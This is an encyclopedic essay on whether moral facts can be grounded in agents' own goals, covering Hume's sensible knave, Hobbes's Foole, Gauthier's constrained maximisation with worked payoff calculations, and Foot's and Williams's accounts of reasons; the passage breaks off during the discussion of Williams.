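# Can moral facts be grounded in an agent's own goals? Instrumental, ideal-advisor and related accounts of morality

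## Why moral facts are hard to build from goals

A moral fact is whatever makes a claim such as "slavery is wrong" true, if anything does. Several theories hold that moral facts are ultimately facts about what would make agents succeed by their own standards. Depending on the theory, that means what serves the agents' goals, what they would want if they were fully informed, what they cannot help aiming at when they act, or what keeps their way of life from failing by its own criteria. These theories are attractive because people clearly have goals. The difficulty is that people want different things, while most people think murder is wrong for everyone, including those who would gain by it.

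Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both seem to state facts. Moral realists think that moral claims, like claims about cats, are meant to state facts, and that some of them are true. Non-cognitivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is voicing disapproval or taking a stand, and that the remark is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that the speaker does mean to state a fact, but that there are no facts of the required kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this to an atheist's view of the claim that God loves you. Goal-based theorists mostly agree with the realists that there are moral facts, and try to explain what those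 facts consist in.

### Reasons and "oughts"

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act for someone, whether or not that person notices it. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, gives the example of Ronnie, who likes dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. Both are invited to a party where there will be dancing. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. It is a reason for Ronnie even if nobody has told him about it, though he may have a better reason to stay at home and finish his tax return.

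Instrumental rationality is the narrower idea of taking suitable means to one's ends. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who decides to give up smoking is rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. Whether the end is worth having doesn't matter, so a careful poisoner can be instrumentally rational. Acting in line with one's own beliefs and ends also doesn't guarantee that one has a reason for what one does. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix it with tonic fits what she wants and believes, but if reasons depend on her desires and her actual circumstances, she has no reason to drink it.

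Some "oughts" hold only because the act serves something the agent wants or needs. "You ought to leave by eight" is true of a traveller who wants to catch the 8.20 train, but it stops being true if she decides not to travel. Philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, call this a hypothetical imperative. Moral "oughts" do not seem to lapse in the same way. A man who reads his friend's letters can't excuse himself by saying he has no interest in the friend's privacy. Kant called such "oughts" categorical, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that the "ought" still applies to people who do not care, which is also true of the rules of etiquette, as Philippa Foot pointed out. It can also mean that the "ought" gives those people a reason to comply. Here, a *categorical requirement* is one that gives every agent a reason to comply, whatever the agent wants.

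### Three claims that clash

The trouble for goal-based morality comes from three claims, each of which has a good deal going for it:

1. Moral requirements give everyone a reason to comply.
2. What an agent has reason to do depends on that agent's goals.
3. Agents' goals differ too much to give all of them the same reasons.

Suppose that torturing people for fun is wrong. The first claim implies that every agent has a reason not to do it. The second implies that each agent has that reason because refraining serves one of the agent's own goals. The third is that there is or could be an agent with no goal that refraining would serve. This agent would both have and lack a reason not to torture, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other moral requirement, so if all three claims are true, there are no moral requirements. The agent only has to be possible, because the first claim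 covers anyone, no matter what that person is like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls a close relative of this puzzle the Central Problem, and traces much ethical theorising since the 1940s to it. Its example is Hitler ordering genocide, which was presumably wrong even if the order served some of his desires and frustrated none. But if an act is wrong only when there is a reason against it, and there is a reason against it only when the agent has a desire that refraining would serve, then whether the order was wrong depended on what Hitler wanted. This version splits the first claim into two parts: some acts are wrong for everyone, and if an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it. Philosophers who reject the first claim reject different parts of it.

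Foot, and later Railton (1986) in *Moral Realism*, reject the link between wrongness and reasons, so an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Gilbert Harman drops the word "everyone" and holds that a moral requirement binds only those who have a reason to comply. T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau reject the second claim and hold that morality has authority over agents independently of their desires. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) classes both as non-naturalists. Michael Smith rejects the third claim, arguing that all agents would come to want the same things if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Schroeder also rejects the third claim. As McPherson explains in *Hypotheticalism*, Schroeder requires so little for an act to promote a desire that every possible agent has some desire that supplies the reason, though not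 necessarily the same one. Christine Korsgaard ties reasons to what would move a rational agent and argues that rationality requires the same of everyone, which could count as rejecting either the second claim or the third.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce keep all three claims and deny that there are moral facts. Joyce accepts Smith's account of what reasons are. He denies only that everyone would end up with the same desires under ideal conditions, since the desires people end up with depend on the ones they started with. Smith's defence of moral facts and Joyce's denial of them therefore differ only over the psychology of humans, or any other agents, under those conditions.

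### Why start from goals at all

Many philosophers drop the second claim, and it may seem the obvious one to drop. The case for keeping it begins with how clearly goals bear on action. Railton thinks that the instrumental conception, despite its faults, gives the clearest idea anyone has of what it is to have a reason. Someone who learns that an act would advance her ends can see at once what counts in favor of it. It would be hard to make sense of a man who sincerely claimed to have an end but insisted that it gave him not even a weak reason to act on it. If he says that he longs to see his daughter graduate but sees no reason to take the train to the ceremony, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't long to see it.

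This is good evidence that goals give some reasons, but much weaker evidence that they give all of them, as the second claim requires. Schroeder presents the general view as a bet that every reason is explained by the agent's psychology in the same way as Ronnie's reason to go to the party. Opponents hold a value-based theory, on which an agent's reasons depend on what is worth achieving. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. A simple desire-based theory implies that he ought to press it, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to, which most people will find the more comfortable answer.

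Philosophers still defend goal-based theories despite such cases, mostly because of the second part of the argument for them, which concerns what sort of facts one has to believe in. Railton gives the example of a collapsed roof. A builder explains that, given the snow, the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. This "ought" can be restated without loss as an "if": if a roof of that design is to bear that load, its rafters must measure at least two inches by eight. Its truth depends only on timber, snow and the wish for a roof that stays up. If moral "oughts" worked the same way, psychology and social science could in principle discover what makes them true.

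A fact that gave every possible agent a reason, whatever the agent cared about, would be much odder. Finlay reports several standing objections to moral facts of any kind. They seem unnecessary for explaining why events happen as they do, and it is hard to explain why they depend on non-moral facts (two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way). If moral facts also have built-in authority over all agents, we must explain where that authority comes from. Someone who holds that practical demands arise from desires, emotions or institutions has less to explain here. Railton writes that morality need rest on nothing "more transcendental than facts about man and his environment".

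The roof example also shows where the difficulty will return. As Railton says, the translation works because builders share a goal, which the context fixes so that nobody has to mention it. A demolition contractor who doesn't share that goal could agree with the whole explanation and still have no use for thicker rafters.

### Three senses of "objective"

Critics often say that a morality built from goals would not be objective. They may be right, but "objective" has at least three meanings in these debates, and the criticism is much more serious on some of them than on others.

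"Objective" can mean independent of what anyone believes, the same for all agents, or independent of all desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral anti-realism illustrates the first meaning with a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would still be made of carbon if everyone thought otherwise, but its value would change if everyone thought it worth more.

Ronnie's reason to go to the party is objective only in the first sense. The dancing counts in favour of his going even if he and all his friends believe there will only be poetry readings. But Bradley has no such reason, and Ronnie would lose his if he stopped liking dancing. Someone might think that different castes have different duties, whatever anyone believes or wants. Those duties would be objective in the first and third senses but not the second. If Smith is right that fully informed agents would all want the same things,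 the resulting reasons would be the same for everyone but would still depend on desire.

Researchers also confuse these two senses. They have run several surveys to find out whether ordinary people think morality is objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of these surveys measured whether people think the same moral truths hold for everybody, which is the second sense rather than the first.

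Railton calls moral properties "objective, though relational". The value he has in mind is value for human beings, and it would not exist without them. Yet in his view, facts about what is good for people are as objective as facts about stones, because they do not depend merely on what anyone takes them to be. Similarly, a person's weight depends partly on her past choices, and so on what she wanted, but she cannot change it by wanting it to be different or by misreading the scales. Whether this is enough to make the view moral realism depends partly on how the term is defined. Finlay finds that all the views called moral realism share only the claim that morality has "some kind or other of independence" from people's attitudes or practices.

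### The sensible knave

The standard test case for goal-based accounts is the "sensible knave" in the *Conclusion* of David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume asks whether everyone who cares about their own happiness does best to practise every moral duty. For most virtues he thinks the answer is easily yes: temperance protects one's health, good manners win company, and kindness is pleasant to feel and to remember. Justice is harder, because the knave can see that no society would survive without respect for property, but also that one well-hidden theft or broken promise will make him richer without bringing society down. So he "observes the general rule" that honesty is the best policy, "and takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating when it is safe and profitable.

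Plato's *Republic* contains an earlier version of Hume's knave. Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. He asks why anyone with such a ring would stay just. Hume's knave has no magic ring, but he can exploit ordinary opportunities such as unlocked doors and trusting partners.

Hume admits that it will be hard to find an answer that satisfies the knave, and then offers three considerations. Honest people feel a revulsion at treachery that no profit outweighs, and they value their peace of mind. Knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to one temptation too many and permanently lose their reputation. Even knaves who are never caught have traded the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The second consideration is a real warning about the odds of being caught,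 but the hard case is a knave who has judged those odds correctly. The first and third describe what an honest person would lose, which is no loss to a man who feels no revulsion at treachery and takes no pleasure in reviewing his own conduct. Hume more or less concedes this when he says that such a man has lost a considerable motive to virtue and that we can expect him to act accordingly.

The knave makes the third of the three claims easy to believe. He wants money, as most people do, and differs from them only in lacking a feeling that most people have.

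In Railton's version, the knave agrees when accused of injustice: "Yes, my attitude is unjust." He then adds, "But what is that to me?" He understands the word, and his schemes depend on telling truly just people from merely respectable ones. He thinks justice is as real as wealth or power, but that moralists have surrounded all three with myths, including the myth that anyone who sees what is just thereby has a reason to do it. He would learn nothing new from an argument that the theft is unjust. To show that he has a reason to leave the money alone, a goal-based theorist has to find an end that taking it would damage, either among his own ends or among those he would have if he knew more or thought harder. Railton does not think such an end must exist, and is prepared to say that the knave acts wrongly even if there is none.

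## Morality as the terms that self-interested agents would accept

Thomas Hobbes describes an earlier figure like Hume's knave, the Foole, in "Of Other Laws of Nature", chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole accepts that people make covenants and sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called injustice. But he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable, since everyone has to look after their own preservation and contentment. He asks why it would be irrational for an heir to kill his father if doing so would gain him a kingdom and leave him safe from everyone afterwards.

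Hobbes gives two answers. The first is that a reckless gamble is still reckless when it pays off, so the Foole can't defend treachery by pointing to traitors who became kings. The second is that nobody survives for long without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can enter or stay in a society only if the others misjudge him, and he can't reasonably rely on their doing so.

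The second answer is more promising, because it concerns what sort of partner other people will accept, not just the odds of getting away with one crime. But Hobbes's Foole "declareth" his opinion, and a sensible Foole would keep it to himself. Hobbes also thought there could be no justice without a power to punish those who break their covenants. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to answer the Foole without relying on punishment.

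### The prisoner's dilemma

Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If 1 is the best result for an agent and 0 the worst, the payoffs to that agent might be:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
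|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Agent cheats** | 1 | 1/3 |

Cheating is better in both columns. Two people who notice this will both cheat and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each.

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) describes ten people who can each pay $5 for a unit of some public good. Every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten, so if they all pay, each comes out $5 ahead. But a person gets only $1 back from the unit they pay for, so each does $4 better by not paying, no matter how many others pay. Pollution and the overgrazing of common land work the same way.

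Gauthier thinks it is premature to conclude that egoism defeats itself. The egoist can reply that he made the best of what the others did, and that their choices, rather than his, harmed him. Showing that everyone would gain if everyone changed gives him no reason to change. Gauthier needs to show that this particular egoist loses by being an egoist, which in 1967 he had denied anyone could show.

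By "egoist" Gauthier means anyone who maximises what they themselves value, so a fanatical conservationist can count as well as a miser. He therefore accepts that reasons depend on the agent's goals, and he sets no limit on how much those goals can differ. But he denies that agents with different goals must have different moral reasons. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with other people's help, and he hopes to derive morality from this.

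### Two kinds of agent

A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever has the highest expected payoff, given what others will probably do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though cheating them would benefit her more, and protects herself against everyone else.

A straightforward maximiser does at least as well as a constrained maximiser against any given move, but the other person's move may depend on what sort of agent he is. If everyone's disposition is visible, constrained maximisers cooperate with one another but not with him, so he always gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 when she meets another constrained maximiser and 1/3 when she meets a straightforward one, which averages 1/2 if the population is evenly divided. She passes up chances to get 1, but he never has those chances. Gauthier stresses that this result doesn't depend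 on reputation. It would hold even for people who faced only one such dilemma in their lives, provided that they could recognise each other's dispositions beforehand.

Gauthier calls people *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. His central argument, as Koons (1994) summarises it, is that others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximiser if she really is one. We can calculate how much more likely they must be for the argument to work.

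### When constraint pays

Let cheating a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation u₂, non-cooperation u₁, and cooperating with a cheat 0. Gauthier writes u″ for u₂ and u′ for u₁. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser recognises and exploits a constrained one who fails to recognise him. Esmaeili (2021) sets out the derivation in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*.

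Both kinds of agent start from an expectation of u₁. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and if they recognise each other she gains u₂ − u₁. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and if he exploits her she loses u₁. Her expected payoff is

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁.

A straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one with probability r, and gains 1 − u₁ if he manages to exploit her. His expected payoff is

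u₁ + rq(1 − u₁).

Hers is higher if and only if

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/[r(u₂ − u₁)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects constrained agents' losses to cheats, which matter more as constrained agents become rarer.

With u₁ = 1/3 and u₂ = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r, so p/q must exceed 3 in an evenly divided population. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.42 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.38 and the straightforward maximiser about 0.43.

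When only a quarter of the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 5, and when only a tenth is, it must exceed 11. If only a tenth is constrained and p and q are again 0.6 and 0.1, she expects 0.32, which is less than she would get by never cooperating with anybody. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, successful recognition must be more than twice as likely as exploitation.

So whether a person benefits from being moral depends on the people he deals with. It also depends on how well he lies, because p and q are averages and a gifted liar deceives people more often than average. Suppose he can fool half the constrained maximisers he meets in the evenly divided population. He then expects 0.5 from cheating, against the 0.42 he could expect if he were honest. Gauthier admits that pretending to be a cooperator can sometimes be the rational policy. He replies that other people may be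 too hard to fool, or the strain of pretending too great, and that a person who has become honest may be unable to stop at will. That is probably true of most people, but a sensible knave can agree and still claim to be an exception.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a different problem, which is that the argument may work only for one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, r is no longer fixed. When p/q = 4, for example, constraint is worthwhile if r is above 1/3. If more than a third of the others will choose constraint, each person does best to choose it too, and if fewer than a third will, each does best not to. An all-honest population and an all-cheating one are therefore both stable, and the calculation doesn't show an agent which to expect.

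Some evidence suggests that people act as if others can read their intentions. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, model players who believe that the other player may detect a decision to cheat, for instance by sensing their guilt. The model reproduces many of the patterns of cooperation found in experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and public-goods games. But someone who cooperates because the other player might detect cheating and act differently as a result can be maximising in the ordinary way. Gauthier's agent, by contrast, keeps her side of the bargain even when she knows that the other has already kept his.

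### The terms of the bargain

In the prisoner's dilemma there is only one plausible way to cooperate, but usually there are many, and they favour different people. Gauthier holds that moral principles are the terms rational people would agree to if they bargained with full knowledge of their own talents and interests.

His rule for finding those terms is *minimax relative concession*. A person's relative concession is the gap between the most she could get from an agreement and what an outcome gives her, divided by the gap between that maximum and what she would have without an agreement. Rational bargainers settle on the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

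Suppose that a neighbour will lend Maya and Tom a boat for ten days if they can agree how to share it. A day's fishing earns Maya £50 and Tom £20, and they can't pay each other. Maya could earn at most £500 and Tom at most £200. If Maya takes eight days, she concedes 20% of her maximum and Tom concedes 80% of his. If they take five days each, both concede half, and any other division makes one of them concede more than half. A rule that maximised total earnings would give Maya all ten days.

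The result depends on what each party would have without an agreement, so someone could improve his position by robbing the other party before bargaining. To prevent this, Gauthier adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that excludes from the starting point anything a person gained by making others worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that the condition is needed because people who agreed under coercion are unlikely to keep to the terms. This is a good reason if the coercion is going to stop, but a poor one if the strong can keep it up with little effort.

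According to the encyclopedia, John Thrasher raises a related objection to the assumption that the bargainers start from symmetrical positions. If symmetry is a substantive requirement of fairness, a theory meant to derive morality from self-interest cannot justifiably assume it.

This bargain is hypothetical. Gauthier imagines it taking place before any social institutions exist, between perfectly rational versions of the parties, so that nobody profits from inherited privilege or skill at haggling. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Contractarians usually answer that imagining the bargain is a way of working out what rationality requires. But the calculation in the last section was about cooperating with real people, who may insist on worse terms.

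Gauthier answers that a constrained maximiser should cooperate only on terms that are close to fair. As Esmaeili explains, someone known to accept any gain, however small, will be offered very little. This shows why a person should refuse poor terms, but the same reasoning may give her partner a reason to be known for demanding more than his fair share.

The imagined bargainers also take no interest in one another's welfare. Gauthier doesn't think real people are like this, but he wants a morality that would still hold if they were, and that doesn't exploit people who care about others. Susan Dimock points out that many cultures train women to put other people's welfare first, so a bargain that counted those preferences could leave women with worse terms. Donald Hubin, however, argues that actual people, who do care about others, may have no reason to keep a bargain designed for people who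 don't.

### From a useful disposition to a rational act

If constraint does benefit an agent, it is rational for the agent to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier also needs it to be rational for the agent to keep a promise when they would gain by breaking it. Darwall (2022) points out that Gauthier moves from the claim that agents should accept the theory of constrained maximisation to the conclusion that the theory is correct.

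Derek Parfit rejected that inference. In his discussion of self-defeating theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He begs the robber to kill the children, because he loves them. Threats are now useless, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but the man's actions under its influence are still irrational. Likewise, it may be rational to become someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is irrational.

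Threats make the difficulty worse. A disposition to carry out terrible threats could also be useful, since other people would give in. If useful dispositions make the resulting acts rational, it would be rational to carry out a threat that had already failed, even if doing so would be disastrous for everyone. Gauthier at first accepted something close to this in his work on nuclear deterrence.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he found a way to separate promises from threats. He now held that an agent should go through with a plan only if doing so will leave her better off than if she had never adopted it. Suppose two farmers agree to help with each other's harvests. Each gains 10 from being helped and loses 4 by helping. The farmer whose crop is already in can refuse to help and keep 10, or help and keep 6. Helping passes the test, because without the agreement he would have had 0. Carrying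 out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not carry it out.

This explains well how being trustworthy differs from being dangerous, but it does little to persuade the Foole, who will ask why he should compare 6 with 0. His crop is already in, so never having made the agreement is no longer an option. He can still refuse, which gets him 10. If instrumental rationality means taking the best available means to one's ends, the Foole has the stronger argument. Gauthier needs a different conception of rationality, one that assesses whole plans over time, and the Foole has not accepted it.

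Jean Hampton found the same gap in Hobbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that if rational people can't cooperate before the contract because each of them would cheat, they will cheat after it for the same reason. Michael Moehler objects that constrained maximisation avoids this problem only by building morality into the idea of practical reason.

Gauthier's last version of the theory, in 2013, makes that criticism easier to make. He gave up both the bargain and the constrained maximiser. He now said that rational cooperators look for outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, and choose among them by the principle of *maximin proportionate gain*. A party's proportionate gain is its gain from cooperation divided by the most it could have gained, and the best outcome is the one in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible.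 Maya and Tom still get five days each. If the old and new rules use the same starting points and maximums, a person's proportionate gain is 1 minus her relative concession, so the two rules always agree.

Gauthier's justification changed between 1983 and 2013. In 1983 he was proud of fighting the egoist "on his own ground", and described the choice to become a cooperator as "the egoist's last act as an egoist". By 2013 cooperation was part of what he meant by rational action. He therefore no longer needs the awkward step from the rationality of a disposition to the rationality of the acts it produces, but he also no longer has an argument against an egoist who doesn't share this idea of rationality.

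### Agents with nothing to bargain with

Peter Danielson tested dispositions like those Gauthier describes by writing them as computer programs. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the programs could respond to one another's principles. The conditional cooperator, which is close to Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against players that would have cooperated anyway.

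With the payoffs used above, a program of each type that played once against every type, including its own, would score as follows:

| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant cheat | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 2/3 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 1/3 |
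| Constant cheat | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 1/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better than the conditional cooperator only because it cheats unconditional cooperators. If the useful disposition is the rational one, as Gauthier says, then it is rational to exploit unconditional cooperators wherever they exist. Some people keep cooperating however others treat them, because they are trusting, devoted or too weak to do anything else. So the problem remains even if one replies that unconditional cooperators do so badly that they will soon disappear, or that they help cheats survive.

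For the same reason, the theory has difficulty covering anyone who has nothing to offer and poses no threat. Gauthier accepted in *Morals by Agreement* that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the theory, since the helpless most need moral protection.

Defenders of this account have tried to include more people in the agreement. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with some accommodation, and that everyone would gain from an insurance scheme covering those who can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who know they are healthy have no self-interested reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on carers contribute by trusting them,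 since trust makes every agreement easier to enforce. Their argument still excludes people who are incapable of trust.

Andrew Cohen proposes that animals can gain moral standing through agreements their owners make. For example, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she gives moral standing to his dog, Rosko, and Jane then has a duty to Rosko himself as well as to Bob. This protects Rosko because Bob is fond of him and Jane needs Bob's cooperation. A stray dog has no one to bargain for it, and if Jane finds that she can manage without Bob, he can no longer bargain for Rosko.

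## Moral requirements that depend on what the agent cares about

If Jane hates to see animals suffer, she has a reason to feed the stray dog even though nobody has bargained for it. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot built an account of morality on reasons like this one. She argued that moral requirements give reasons to people who care about such things as justice and the relief of suffering, and that nobody had shown that they give reasons to anyone else. She knew this would seem heretical, because even philosophers who rejected most of Kant's ethics thought he had proved that moral judgements can't be hypothetical imperatives. She later abandoned the view and looked for moral standards in human nature.

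### Etiquette and morality

Foot agrees with Kant that the moral "should", unlike advice about which train to catch, applies to people whatever they want. But many other uses of "should" do too. In her example, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him, but the secretary will not withdraw the statement, because the rule is enough to support it. Etiquette likewise requires people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. Yet few would say that the rule in itself gives such people a reason to comply. So a "should" can apply to someone regardless of his desires without giving him a reason to act.

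Anyone who thinks that the moral "should" is different has to explain how. Foot put this problem as a dilemma in an earlier version of the argument, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971). If every "should" of this kind gives reasons, people can create reasons by making up silly rules. If only some do, it isn't enough to insist that moral considerations "just do" give reasons, because a devotee of etiquette could say the same about etiquette.

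One of several explanations the 1972 paper considers is that it is irrational to ignore morality. Foot replies that people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, which a successful thief need not do. She writes that such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", because he isn't breaking a rule he has accepted and can consistently rob others while wanting nobody to rob him.

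Another explanation is that we simply have to do what morality demands. Foot asks what "have to" could mean here. A man has to go along if stronger men are dragging him. Someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job. But moral requirements are supposed to hold without force or penalties, even for people who have accepted no such commitment. Foot suspects that all that remains is a feeling produced by strict moral teaching. People can feel that they are falling when they are not moving, and they may likewise feel bound when they are not.

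Foot's opponents could accept this guess about psychology and still believe that the feeling is accurate. Her challenge to them is stronger than her diagnosis, but it is narrower than it looks, because Kant did argue that immorality is inconsistent. Lapshin (2026), in *Philippa Foot on Hypothetical and Categorical Imperatives*, points to Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. According to Kant, the man wills something that would destroy the conditions under which people lend. Foot thinks other philosophers have refuted such arguments often enough, and she doesn't repeat the refutations. She claims to show that people who reject Kant's derivation of morality from reason have no other ground for believing his conclusion.

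Lapshin also objects to the club example. The member agreed to follow the rules when he joined, so his answer may sound wrong because he is breaking that agreement, which is a moral fault. This seems right about the club, but nobody joins etiquette, and the objection doesn't apply to the invitation example. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, repeats D. Z. Phillips's related objection that a member who finds the rules a burden can resign from the club, but nobody can resign from morality. Foot had already granted this in 1971. She wrote that a man can avoid being a bad husband by staying single, but he can't avoid being just or unjust. He can't escape the description, but he can still ask why he should mind it, just as a rude man can ask why he should mind being called rude.

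### Wanting other people's good

Kant thought that a morality of hypothetical imperatives must be selfish, and many readers will suspect the same. He held that people who are not acting out of respect for the moral law always seek their own pleasure or happiness. In his early lectures, he said that the rule about lying under such a system would be "If it harms thee to lie do not lie".

Foot thinks this is bad psychology. People care about the suffering of others and want to help them for their own sake, not to gain a reputation for kindness or the pleasure of having helped. Kant worried that someone who acts on such wants will do the right thing only by luck. The worry is fair for a shopkeeper who is honest because it pays, since honesty might stop paying. It doesn't apply to charity, because a charitable person aims at the good of others, which is also the point of the virtue.

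Justice and honesty are harder for Foot to explain, as they were for Hume, because neither has a single aim as charity does. An honest act may do nobody any good. Foot suggests that an honest man might care about the good that honest dealing generally brings, and that he also "wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours" and so dislikes even harmless lies. This describes many honest people well, but it gives the sensible knave no more reason to be honest than Hume's answers did.

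She also distinguishes what a person wants from what he feels like doing. Someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even on mornings when the idea does not appeal to him. A person devoted to justice can have a reason to go to a tedious meeting. So on her view, moral agents need not drop their principles whenever their mood changes.

But their devotion could fade. A critic will say that a man who has stopped caring about suffering ought to care. Foot agrees that this is a correct use of the moral "ought", but denies that it gives him a reason to start caring. If the "ought" means "morally ought", he already knows that morality requires it. If it is supposed to mean something more, Foot says she has "never found anyone who could explain" what. He may still be making a mistake, since selfishness can ruin his own life as well as other people's. But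 that is a different point from the critic's, and it won't be true of every selfish man.

Foot thinks that we cling to the categorical imperative because we are afraid of what other people, or we ourselves, might turn into. She responds with the example of the siege of Leningrad, whose citizens depended for years on one another's devotion to the city and, as far as she knew, were not troubled that this devotion was contingent. She would like people to think of themselves as volunteers who have banded together against inhumanity and oppression. The picture is attractive, but besides relying on volunteers, the Soviet authorities shot deserters. Foot's volunteers may also use force against people who don't share their aims, but they can't say that those people are ignoring a reason.

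### Beck's comparison with logic

In her 1971 paper, Foot suggested that we could safely stop applying "should" to outsiders. Members of a team, or of a gang planning to rob a bank, say what should be done in view of their shared aims, and moral people could talk in the same way. They would lose only one of their ways of expressing hostility to people who don't share their aims. Lewis White Beck (1971) replied in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives* that something is wrong with an ethical system that doesn't let us condemn a set of hypothetical imperatives because the ends behind it are unworthy. On his reading, Kant's categorical imperative serves this purpose as a second-order principle, which tests the maxims people act on and so determines which hypothetical imperatives they may follow.

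This is a good objection to the proposed change in how we talk. It is weaker against the 1972 paper, where Foot relies on the ordinary moral "ought" and can say that the bank robbers are acting wrongly, though not that they have a reason to stop.

Beck then suggests that ethics is more like logic than like etiquette. A traveller can escape a code of manners by going to a country with different customs, but logic is the same everywhere. Suppose someone argues that the street is wet if it is raining, that it isn't raining, and that the street must therefore be dry. He has made a mistake, since someone may have washed the street, and it would be odd to explain the mistake by telling him that he will lose his reputation as a logician. He ought to reason validly, whatever else he wants. Beck admits that nobody can prove this without using logic and so begging the question. If that doesn't make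 logic optional, the lack of a non-moral proof that we ought to be moral doesn't make morality optional either.

Beck is right that a standard can have authority without an independent proof. Nobody can dismiss logic, though, because everyone who draws conclusions is engaged in something that fallacies damage. The man in the example is trying to work out whether the street is dry, and the fallacy spoils his attempt. But immorality needn't spoil what the thief is trying to do. To complete the comparison, Beck would have to show that everyone who acts is engaged in something that immorality damages. He doesn't show this, and he reports that Kant thought we could never comprehend the necessity of the moral law.

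### Internal and external reasons

Foot asked her opponents for a proof that morality gives everyone reasons, but said little about why reasons should depend on what people want. Bernard Williams tried to explain why. Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, distinguished two ways to understand the claim that someone has a reason to do something. If the act would serve none of the person's motives, the claim is false on the internal reading but can still be true on the external one. Williams argued that only internal claims are ever true. Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, stated the condition more exactly, saying that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route from the motivations he already has".

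The case of the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin comes from the 1979 paper. Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, even though his desire for a gin and tonic would explain his drinking it, exactly as it would if the bottle held gin. For Williams, a desire gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if the person is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, as Ronnie did, although Williams adds that the unknown fact has to be fairly closely relevant to what the person does.

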